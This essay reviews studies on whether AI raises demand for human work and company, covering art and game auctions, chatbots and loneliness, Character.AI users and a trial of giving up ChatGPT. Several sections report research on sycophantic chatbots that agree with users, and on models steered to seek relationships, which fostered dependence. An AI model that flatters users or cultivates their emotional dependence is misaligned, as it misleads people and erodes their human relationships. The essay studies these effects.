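In a discussion of the relational sector with Imas and Patel, Trammell said he expects new products, rather than human services, to absorb the spending that AI frees up, "though it could go either way". He asked them to imagine a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation. The Mongolian knows of a few things that machines might one day provide, such as yurts, yoghurt and transport as good as a horse, and a few that need a human, such as singing. He might conclude that people will soon have all the yurts and yoghurt they want and spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact people invented thousands of new things to buy, and the share of spending that goes to singers stayed negligible.

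Trammell pressed the point in a comment under Imas's essay. At any given time, the rich spend a larger share of their money on human performers and craftsmen than the poor do, and he thinks this has been true since the Dark Ages. Yet people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, and they spend almost nothing on performers. He concludes that we can't use today's billionaires to predict how ordinary people will spend once they are as rich, because there will be new machine-made things to buy by then. Meta's planned "universe of personalized content" would be one example.

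Imas answers that performers are the wrong example. Education, care, hospitality and therapy already employ nearly 50 million Americans. In an example he gave Patel, AI has taken over a doctor's paperwork and phone calls, and her only remaining task is to tell patients their diagnoses. If patients will pay more to hear the diagnosis from her, her job belongs to the relational sector.

Imas's argument therefore depends largely on why people pay for nurses and teachers now. They may value the human, or they may have no machine that can lift a patient or keep order in a class of thirty. Spending figures look the same in both cases, so Imas would distinguish them by asking customers what they would pay for a service with and without a person doing each task. Nobody has collected such data on any scale. He accepts that his argument fails if the preference for humans turns out to be weak or holds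 in too few jobs.

Thompson could be right about people even if Trammell is right in this dispute, because spending on human involvement could fall as a share of a much larger economy and still be several times what it is today.

### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, looked directly for a human premium, which is the extra amount people pay, or the higher rating they give, when they believe a person rather than an AI produced something. The two economists built a small market with 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 computer games.

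Each human designer began with a basic game, such as falling blocks, and exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI coding agent to improve it, testing the game between rounds. For the AI-only games, a language model wrote one paragraph of ideas for the same agent, with no testing. Buyers tried a game and then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the basic version. The experimenters drew the price at random, as with the T-shirts, so buyers did best by naming their true maximum.

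In the first study, buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Games by professionals from creative industries did better than those by amateurs, but still worse than the AI's. Buyers rated the AI's games more fun, more polished and more creative.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether buyers cared who had designed a game by telling only some of them whether it was a person or an AI. Across the studies, buyers valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when they didn't know the designer, and 6.0 cents more when they did. A preference for human work should have reduced that gap substantially. Buyers who weren't told couldn't identify the designer; they gave AI games a 59 per cent chance of being human-designed and human games 58 per cent. Those who were told remembered correctly for 93 per cent of games. Also telling buyers that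 their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly six cents either way on the change between the two averages, so the experiment may have missed a small premium that buyers placed on human involvement. But even a six-cent premium would have done little more than cancel the AI's lead.

The designers didn't expect the AI to beat them. Before seeing its ideas, amateurs predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Thompson was probably right to worry about self-interest, because people who make things for a living may overestimate how much customers care that a person made them.

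### Why studies of art find a premium

Many other experiments, in which researchers change only the label on a picture or poem, do find a bias against work with an AI label. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews this work and reports that people like a painting less, and find it less beautiful, profound and valuable, when they are told that AI made it. AI labels have similar effects on music. In 16 experiments on creative writing, readers consistently marked down passages that carried an AI label, according to Open Forum's *Of art and artifice*. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias was extremely hard to remove.

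Part of the conflict disappears when researchers ask people what they would give up for human writing. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and half knew ChatGPT had. The second group rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the biggest drops for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. Abel and Johnson then asked everyone how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of dull typing they would do, to read the ending. The two groups offered almost exactly the same. Even the 37 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing didn't do so.

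Readers answered these questions in the middle of the story, when they may have just wanted to know what happened next. The label might matter more to someone choosing a book in a shop. But the experiment is a good reason to discount surveys such as *Struggle Premium* (2026), in which 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

Real payment can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mandel and Imas's bidders were also spending real money and still offered much more for a print made by a person.

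| Study | What people judged | Measure | Human premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel and Imas | An art print to keep | Real bids | Yes, and exclusivity adds more to human work |
| Abel and Johnson | A short story | Ratings | Yes |
| Abel and Johnson | The story's ending | Real money and work | None found |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A minute or so of a game | Real money | None found |
| *Struggle Premium* | Creative work in general | Stated willingness to pay | 72.9 per cent say yes |

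The type of good probably matters. A print hangs on the wall for years, and its owner can tell visitors about the artist, whereas a player finishes the game in a minute. This fits earlier research on handmade goods, as reviewed in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026), which found that people prefer human work most strongly when a product shows something about its owner. A cleaner test would sell several kinds of good to the same people. The experiment registered as *Valuing AI Art* was designed along those lines, with auctions of artworks and of mugs printed with poems in summer 2026.

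Lack of exclusivity may also keep the human premium small for computer games. Anyone can copy a game, so one person's purchase doesn't stop others from having it. Mandel and Imas's results suggest that the premium is smallest in that situation.

The games also had no purely human version, since an AI coding agent built all of them. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) reports Mandel and Imas's finding that even slight AI involvement greatly lowers the value of art, as if it contaminated the work. If players feel the same way about games, the "human" games had already lost most of their premium. Art made with AI can still sell for high prices, however. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) describes the first auction of AI art at Christie's, which raised $728,784, including $277,200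 for a single work. Buyers at that sale could still connect the work to a named artist.

Finally, people seem to value the human label more when they can compare it with an AI label. Horton and colleagues (2023), in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, found that people valued art labelled as human-made above art labelled as AI-made. But people didn't value the same piece as highly when the experiment didn't mention AI, according to a summary by Columbia Business School. This is the best support in these studies for Thompson's prediction about art, because it suggests that the presence of AI art makes a human origin valuable.

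We can learn little from the games about the effect of familiarity, which social networks offer, because every designer was a stranger to the buyer. Conlon and Schwardmann say that a relationship between a particular maker and customer might bring out a preference that a label alone doesn't.

### Proving that a person was involved

Sellers can charge a premium for human work only if buyers believe a person made it, and buyers often can't tell. Without labels, AI work can earn that premium too. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-generated, and then named a favourite. People thought their own favourite was human-made 77 per cent of the time, while everyone else thought so of the same pictures 55 per cent of the time. This was equally true of favourites AI had made. Even among those who most disliked AI art,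 at least a third chose an AI picture they believed a person had made.

Suppose buyers would pay £30 for a bowl design if they knew a person made it and £20 if they knew AI did, but they can't tell which is which. If half the designs on sale are human, a sensible buyer offers £25 for any of them. If AI's share rises to 90 per cent, the offer falls to £21. A human designer who can prove her authorship gains £5 in the first case and £9 in the second. Cheap AI output can therefore make proof of human origin more valuable even if nobody's tastes change. The proof will soon be worthless, though, unless it is harder for an impostor to get than for her.

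McGurk and Khachaturov want governments to treat such proof as infrastructure for workers, not as a badge for luxury goods. They have three kinds of work in mind: care and therapy, where clients pay for someone's presence; crafts, where buyers pay for the maker's touch; and professions such as law and medicine, where somebody has to answer for mistakes. Existing technical standards can record a file's history, including any use of AI, but not whether a person's judgement mattered to the result. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore propose recording who made the final decisions and who is responsible for them. They also warn against collecting those records by constantly monitoring workers.

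They admit that the premium they expect is mostly a forecast. Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI-generated work, shows that some artists want a separate market, but it doesn't show that buyers will keep paying more there. The premium might also support only a few workers, because the main customers would be rich people and institutions that need a human to take responsibility.

McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers to rely on knowing the maker until certificates exist. That could favour a social network whose users know each other. People hardly need a certificate for a message from an old schoolfriend, but they might for a stranger's video in a recommended feed. Labels for AI-made posts are an early attempt to provide such certificates.

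### From human-made goods to human company

Imas says that people will pay more for human involvement because AI makes them richer, which would apply even to someone who has never used a chatbot. Thompson's second premise is that people want each other more because they spend time with AI. Even if Imas is right, his argument doesn't support that premise, because higher incomes could raise spending on tutors and restaurants everywhere without making heavy AI users any keener on company than other people.

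People may pay more for human-made goods without wanting more mutual contact. The two overlap in services such as therapy or piano lessons, where the customer pays for someone to respond. Growth in these services would mean more contact, but much of it would be in person. Richer households could buy more lessons and dinners but would have no more free time, so some of the hours may come from time they now spend on Instagram. Meta can't make up for that lost use by charging richer users more, because the app is free.

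Imas observes that very rich people spend a lot of time on online platforms trying to get other humans to hear and discuss their thoughts, a desire social networks are well placed to serve. An audience of chatbots presumably wouldn't satisfy them. If more people want a human audience as they get richer, networks will have plenty of people posting, but they will also need people willing to watch.

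Thompson's prediction is also about change over time, and a label study measures the gap between human and AI work only once. The gap could grow as AI becomes common, or shrink as people get used to it. It could also grow because people will pay less for AI work, even if they won't pay more for human work. The little evidence on familiarity with AI doesn't suggest that the premium is growing. Abel and Johnson found that the effect of the AI label didn't differ significantly between people who knew AI well and people who didn't. In the first games study, 83 per cent of participants already used AI tools, and they showed no detectable premium. To find out whether AI use raises the value of human work, researchers could repeat the same auction every year, or randomly give some people much more access to AI than others and compare their bids.

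## Whether talking to an AI satisfies the want for company

In April 2025, fifteen months before Thompson wrote a speech for him, Zuckerberg described AI as a source of company in its own right. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has "fewer than three friends" but "demand for meaningfully more", something like 15, according to 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends*. He expected people to use AI for many social purposes and thought society would eventually see why this was rational. He doubted that chatbots would replace seeing friends in person, which he considered better when possible. According to Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025), he envisioned chatbots "as an extension of your friend network".

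Neither of Zuckerberg's numbers is well supported. The closest match 404 Media could find for "fewer than three" friends was a 2024 survey of men for Talkspace, an online therapy company. The men averaged five general friends, three close friends and two best friends, so the figure fits only best friends. Zuckerberg seems to have cited the figure of 15 from memory, and few people would have time for that many friends. If 15 friends shared the 35 minutes a day that the average American spends socialising, each would get about 16 minutes a week.

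His broader point, that many people want more company than they have, doesn't depend on these figures. *I've spent 25 years studying loneliness* (Routledge, 2026) reports that around half of adults in a 2025 American Psychological Association survey said they felt isolated, left out or short of companionship.

Justin McLeod, then chief executive of the dating app Hinge, called Zuckerberg's idea "an extraordinarily reductive view of what a friendship is" (Lake, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg's dream for AI chatbots to become your friend*). He compared a chatbot that always says the right thing to junk food, which is pleasant at first but leaves people worse off, and predicted that chatbots would displace human relationships. McLeod had a commercial interest, since Hinge makes its money by introducing people to each other. Routledge, a psychologist without that interest, objects that friendship also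 involves being needed, and that chatbots "don't need us".

Zuckerberg and McLeod both treat AI as a substitute for some human company but disagree about how good a substitute it is. Thompson's argument depends on it being a poor one. In his account, AI takes up enough of people's time to isolate them but still leaves them wanting other people. If a chatbot satisfied a lonely user, that user would have less reason to look for friends on Instagram, although Meta might still profit by supplying the chatbot.

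### A stranger, a chatbot and a journal

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and her colleagues compared texting a chatbot with texting a person among 296 first-semester students, many of whom had just left their friends and families. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the team randomly assigned each student one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a sentence about their day.

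Li's team tried to make Sam an ideal friend. Sam ran on a small OpenAI model instructed to listen, show empathy and be positive. It could refer to things a student had mentioned days earlier. Students in both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day.

The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feelings such as being left out, before the experiment and again on day 15. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted another student, and by about 2 per cent among both chatbot users and journal writers. Only the students with a human partner were significantly less lonely than before.

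Sam's one benefit was that students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal. In an interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li compares Sam to a painkiller that treats the symptom for a while.

Her team then kept the chat rooms open for another week to see who came back without being asked. A third of the human pairs carried on, compared with 14 per cent of the chatbot users and 3 per cent of the journal writers. About a third of the students with human partners also exchanged contact details. This evidence is useful because it records what students did with their own time, whereas the loneliness scores are self-reported.

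A lack of sympathy doesn't explain Sam's poor result. The researchers had a GPT model rate about 2,000 of the daily conversations for empathy, and it scored Sam well above the human partners, though it may overrate another GPT model's style. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to support someone else, which is close to Routledge's objection. She also points out that a fellow student can introduce you to more people. The experiment can't show which of these mattered more.

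*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports two limitations. The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which may have given them an advantage. Most of the students also weren't very lonely at the start, so the result may not apply to a housebound widower with nobody to text. UBC adds that the study doesn't show chatbots making anyone lonelier. The study therefore supports only part of Thompson's argument, because the chatbot left the students' want for company roughly unchanged rather than increasing it.

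### Why other experiments find that chatbots help

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. Both drops were about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider small. YouTube made no reliable difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

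De Freitas and colleagues then ran a longer study, in which 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions. The chatbot users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it.

The chatbot users' loneliness seems to have returned between sessions. On the fifth day, for example, their average loneliness score just after chatting was 28.9, compared with 33.1 in the control group. Since a typical session lowered scores by about six points, they had probably started that day at around 35, no less lonely than people who hadn't used the chatbot. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the benefit in its abstract as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

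The two sets of results are therefore compatible. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt minutes after a conversation, and Li's team measured how lonely people were after two weeks. Talking to an AI could relieve loneliness each time without making a person less lonely two weeks later.

The human partners also differed in whether the relationship could continue. A student on the same campus can become a friend, but a stranger on a paid survey site disappears after 15 minutes and has little time to offer more than a chatbot can.

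The choice of comparison group also matters. In the study by Li's team, writing one sentence a day did just as well as the chatbot, whose 2 per cent improvement might have looked like a small success if the team had tested only the chatbot. In the week-long study, loneliness also fell steadily among people who only answered the questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Almost any activity would look good compared with sitting alone for 15 minutes with no phone.

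A larger trial supports this explanation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

Even the short-term relief depends on what kind of AI people use. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. A warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. A businesslike assistant, which helped with any topic but offered no emotional response, reduced it by 2.1 points, and a bot that could do only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar made no difference. The companion seemed to help more mainly because it made people feel heard. They rated it 71 out of 100 for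 this, and the assistant 25.

### Sympathy with and without a label

Researchers have also tested whether people respond differently to the same comfort when they know it comes from a machine, much as the art experiments did with pictures. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that people often rate AI's replies to emotional problems as more supportive than human replies. It cites a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI can make people feel heard, but less so when the reply is labelled as AI.

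In their first experiment, De Freitas and colleagues told some participants that they would be talking to a person, then connected them to the chatbot. Only 37 per cent were fooled. On a scale that combines feeling lonely with feeling unconnected, those who were fooled averaged 25.6 afterwards, compared with 34.5 for people who knew they were talking to an AI. Both groups used the same software, so the difference might come from believing that someone is there. But the comparison includes only 32 people who were fooled, and they may have believed they were talking to a person because their conversation happened to go well.

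People also expected less from a chatbot than they got. Those who knew they would be talking to an AI predicted an average score of 43.6 on that scale, nine points worse than the actual average. People who talked to a human predicted their feelings fairly accurately.

People show a clearer preference for comfort from other people when they say what they want before they get it. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and rate the kinds of help they wanted, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People wanted understanding and reassurance much more from a person than from an AI, but had no clear preference between the two for practical advice.

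Using AI seems to weaken people's preference for discussing personal issues with a human. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people had short daily conversations with ChatGPT for four weeks. According to Shi and colleagues, the participants initially preferred humans to AI for discussing personal issues, but among those told to talk to ChatGPT about personal matters, the preference for humans fell by 10.3 per cent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Among those who could talk about anything, the preference for humans fell by 5.4 per cent and the preference for AI rose by 9.5 per cent. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics.

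This counts against Thompson's second premise, because people in the trial who confided in the AI came to value human listeners less. The trial followed the same people over time, unlike the label experiments on art and games.

The answers are only stated preferences, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and someone who prefers to talk to a chatbot about a bad day may still want friends to go dancing with. But they think the change could affect even people who never look for an AI companion. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email to a colleague, mention being upset, get a kind reply and remember it next time. Shi and colleagues argue that each good experience makes a chatbot more attractive relative to friends, who may be asleep or busy. If they're right, Thompson can't assume that using AI for work will have no effect on how people spend their evenings.

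### Who looks for companionship on Character.AI

We can learn little from these trials about people who have chosen to spend months with an AI companion. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Half had used it for more than a year. The paper later appeared in Nature Human Behaviour.

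Only 12 per cent said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51 per cent used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the chatbot they talked to most. Among the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93 per cent had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, so a user whose chatbot plays a boyfriend may be enjoying a story more than a relationship.

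People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and they were also more willing to tell chatbots personal things. But single users were slightly less likely than others to say they came for companionship.

Users who came to chatbots for companionship had lower well-being. After the researchers allowed for how intensively people used chatbots, the gap was about as large as the one between single users and users with partners. Seeking companionship from chatbots went with lower well-being to about the same degree whether people had many confidants or few, so it didn't seem to make up for having few friends.

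Among people who used the app mainly for companionship, those more willing to share personal thoughts and feelings had clearly lower well-being, although in human relationships confiding usually goes with feeling better. Greater willingness to share went with very slightly higher well-being among people who used the app mainly for something else. This difference appeared when users were grouped by their own account of their main reason for using the app. When Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how they described their chatbot instead, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

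One possible explanation is that people in serious trouble have more to confide, and would have low well-being even if Character.AI didn't exist. Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 61 per cent involved emotional distress and 18 per cent suicidal thoughts.

A correlation between heavy disclosure to a chatbot and low well-being doesn't show that one causes the other. Suppose a woman moves to a city where she knows nobody, feels miserable, and starts telling a chatbot about it every night. A survey would record heavy disclosure and low well-being, both caused by the move, whether the chatbot was making her worse, helping a little or doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these possibilities apart, because they asked about well-being only once.

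Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) goes further than the paper by stating that people with few friends "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The survey found only a correlation, because it did not measure their loneliness before and after. The paper's figures also show that, overall, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, and that this association was stronger among people with small social networks. Neither correlation proves that chatbots help or harm these people.

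The way the researchers measured well-being also makes a correlation likely. Three of the six questions concern loneliness, social support and belonging, so people who are short of company will tend to score low, and they are also the ones who seek it from chatbots. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for the size of people's networks, but not for how intensively they used chatbots, the well-being gap was less than half as large.

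Surveying the same people over time helps show whether isolation leads to chatbot use, chatbot use leads to isolation, or both. Folk and Dunn, who also worked on the UBC trial, surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. Both effects were small and similar in size. On a separate measure of general social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected.

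Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call this a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be causing both changes. The MIT and OpenAI trial has a similar weakness, even though it was an experiment. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and socialised less, but the researchers had assigned them a type of conversation and let them choose how much to use it.

### The social snack

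Several of these researchers make the same comparison as McLeod. Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", Folk calls it "social junk food", and Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which she would recommend to someone who was starving but not as a replacement for meals. The comparison reflects a theory that AI reduces the desire for company without satisfying it.

Loneliness is unpleasant, but it gives people a reason to phone a friend. If a chatbot relieves the loneliness for an evening, they may not make the call. They have no more human contact than before and, after enough evenings like this, probably have less.

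The theory therefore predicts that a person's unmet want for contact will seem to shrink after each conversation with an AI but will grow over months, while the person makes less effort to see anyone. Thompson also expects the unmet want to grow, but his argument depends on people acting on it. The table compares these predictions with the possibilities that AI company works as well as human company, or that it makes people more willing to seek each other out.

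| What AI company does | Loneliness just after a chat | Loneliness months later | Effort to see people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies, like a meal | Falls | Stays lower | Falls |
| Dulls the appetite, like a snack | Falls | No better, or worse | Falls |
| Isolates people, as Thompson argues | Little lasting change | Rises | Rises |
| Prepares people for company | May fall | Falls | Rises |

The loneliness results fit the snack theory fairly well. De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely just after a conversation, Li's team found no lasting benefit after two weeks, and Folk and Dunn found slightly more isolation months later. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely and had more contact with others. But they may have gone back to asking colleagues for help, so the result doesn't show that AI had reduced their desire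 for company.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing the want for company. They had 592 people discuss a personal problem with one of two AIs. One was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and supported their views, and the other stayed neutral. The participants then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, relative or partner whom they would normally ask for advice. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also expected that making the other person understand would take more effort. Both effects were larger for friends and relatives than for partners.

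That result is consistent with AI reducing people's want for company, at least after one conversation about one problem. To see whether the effect lasted, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those using AI talked to it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They rated their satisfaction with their human interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral AI. But they spent just as much time with other people.

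So the snack theory's prediction about effort wasn't borne out within three weeks, although participants' attitudes had begun to shift that way. A longer study might find a change in behaviour, or the change in attitudes might fade. Both groups used a chatbot, so these comparisons also concern flattery more than AI in general. Many people would choose a flattering chatbot, though. When another 500 participants tried three unlabelled styles of AI, 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because it seemed to understand them best.

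Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt a reply Thompson could make, that people will turn back to each other when they notice that AI isn't satisfying them. The researchers adjusted the inner workings of an AI model to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. At first, people found the eager versions more engaging than the reserved ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4. Users of the eager versions also felt less understood as the weeks passed.

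Yet these users were sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the AI. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, even though they had learned that the AI was less enjoyable than it had seemed. If people who are disappointed with AI seek more of it, they won't necessarily turn to a social network when they want more company.

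Evidence that warm chatbots directly reduce the wish to see people is weaker. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria in which students who read about an emotionally intelligent chatbot reported less desire to socialise offline than students who read about a robotic one. But the students only imagined the conversations, and people can guess wrongly how a chatbot will affect them, as De Freitas and colleagues' participants did.

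AI can also lead people to make more effort with each other. After McLeod's criticism, a Meta spokesperson pointed to Zuckerberg's remark that people use AI to work out how to have a difficult conversation with a girlfriend or a boss. Maheshka, Folk and Dunn tested this use in 2026, the Association for Psychological Science reports. They asked people to think of a hard conversation they needed to have. Half then prepared for it with an AI, while the rest talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's encouraging manner didn't spoil the real conversation for them, even when the other person reacted differently. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin.

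## Whether using AI changes how much time people spend with others

People rarely use chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations. They more often ask for a recipe, an explanation or a better-worded email, which they might once have got from a relative or a colleague.

Zhao and colleagues took AI away from daily users to test whether such practical uses affect how much people see each other. In most earlier experiments, researchers gave people a chatbot and observed the effects, which gets harder as more people already use one.

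### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and enrolled 625. All 625 used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Most used it mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

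After a week of normal use, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 people to go 14 days without AI assistants and 319 to a control group that went one day without. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. The researchers had the control group give up AI for a day, instead of not at all, so that both groups would feel they were in a similar study. They hoped this would stop people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and would keep dropout similar in the two groups.

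Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's scores are) more in the two-week group than in the control group (p = 0.03). A drop of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to being less lonely than about 54 per cent of people. The p-value means that a gap at least this large would appear about 3 per cent of the time if giving up AI made no difference.

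The participants also reported on their social lives in three longer surveys and in short daily questionnaires. The table shows how much more each measure rose in the two-week group than in the control group.

| Measure | Difference in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| In-person interactions (longer surveys) | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| People interacted with each day (daily reports) | 0.15 | 0.007 |
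| Time spent socialising (daily reports) | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent working (daily reports) | −0.05 | 0.576 |

The evidence is stronger for how many people participants saw than for how much time they spent with them. The average difference in socialising time over the two weeks could easily be chance, although the paper's abstract describes a significant rise. There is clearer evidence that the gap between the groups widened as the days passed (p < 0.001), which makes sense if people need a while to find someone to do things with.

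Working time hardly changed, so people don't seem to have taken the extra contact out of their working day. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* points out that this doesn't show whether they got as much done. The break also didn't noticeably improve people's mood or general well-being.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, when everyone could use AI again, the loneliness gap was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02) among the 442 people who answered a final survey. Those who had taken the long break said they were using AI less than the control group. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use, so reduced use may not explain why the gap lasted. The final survey didn't measure contact with others, so we don't know whether the long-break group was still seeing more people.

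Zhao and colleagues don't list social media use among their outcomes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people who gave up ChatGPT spent more or less time on apps like Instagram.

### What people did instead

At the end, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed. About 42 per cent of the answers described an improvement, another 42 per cent described little or no change, and 9 per cent described a worse or mixed experience.

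In 19 per cent of the answers, people said they had looked for more interaction, for instance by staying longer in conversations or contacting someone. About 9 per cent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, and a similar share mentioned feeling more present when talking to others. In 7.7 per cent, people said they had asked another person for something they would normally have asked AI for, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague.

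Zhao and colleagues put most weight on this last explanation. Suppose a man rings his mother to ask how long to roast a chicken. She tells him, then talks about her knee and asks about his job. If he asks ChatGPT instead, he gets the cooking time in seconds and has ten more minutes to himself, but he and his mother don't talk. This is displacement even though he spent almost no time using AI.

Only about 20 people described doing this, if everyone who finished the experiment answered the question. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because people may not notice a phone call they didn't make. The explanation also has some indirect support, since loneliness fell no further among people who normally spent a lot of time on ChatGPT each day than among those who spent less. If AI isolated people mainly by taking up their time, the heaviest users should have benefited most from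 stopping.

People with older ChatGPT accounts had a larger drop in loneliness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. For example, someone who has used it for three years may have lost the habit of calling home with questions. But people who took up ChatGPT early probably differ from later users in other ways.

The researchers also checked whether people's social lives halfway through the break helped explain their loneliness at the end. Spending more time socialising and being more satisfied with it both seemed to reduce loneliness, and satisfaction contributed about twice as much. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had randomly assigned only the break from AI, so people who already felt less lonely after a week may have socialised more as a result.

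### How far to trust the result

The participants knew which group they were in, and the figures on contact are all self-reported, so expectations could have affected the results. Someone paid $80 to give up AI for a fortnight may expect to benefit, and may notice more of their conversations with other people. The control group, who got $5.71 for their one day, had less reason to expect anything. But people who wanted to report a benefit would presumably also have reported a better mood, and the group that gave up AI didn't.

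The sample leaves out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week. These people probably rely on it most, and the effect on them could be larger or smaller.

A fifth of the participants didn't complete the survey at the end of the break. Unusually, more people left the control group (26 per cent) than the group with the harder task (14 per cent), perhaps because the control group had less money at stake. If those who left the control group were busy people with full social lives, those who remained would be lonelier than average, and the break would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropout, but only using what they had measured. Of those who finished in the two-week group, 19 per cent had broken the rules at least once, which probably made the effect look smaller.

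They also departed from their registered analysis, which compared the first survey with the last, by including all the surveys in between in their main results. This makes better use of the data, but choosing a method after registration leaves some room to pick the one that gives the clearer answer. They report that a version of the original comparison, reweighted for dropout, gave effects of similar size in the same direction.

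A bigger problem is that the study's sample size was chosen to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect it found for loneliness. When a study is too small to reliably detect an effect, only large estimates reach significance, so significant results tend to be too large. The p-value for loneliness implies a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, and the range for in-person interactions is about 0.03 to 0.34. We can be more confident that the effects exist than about how big they are.

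OpenAI funded the participants' compensation through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis. The funding is a minor concern because the findings don't flatter OpenAI's product.

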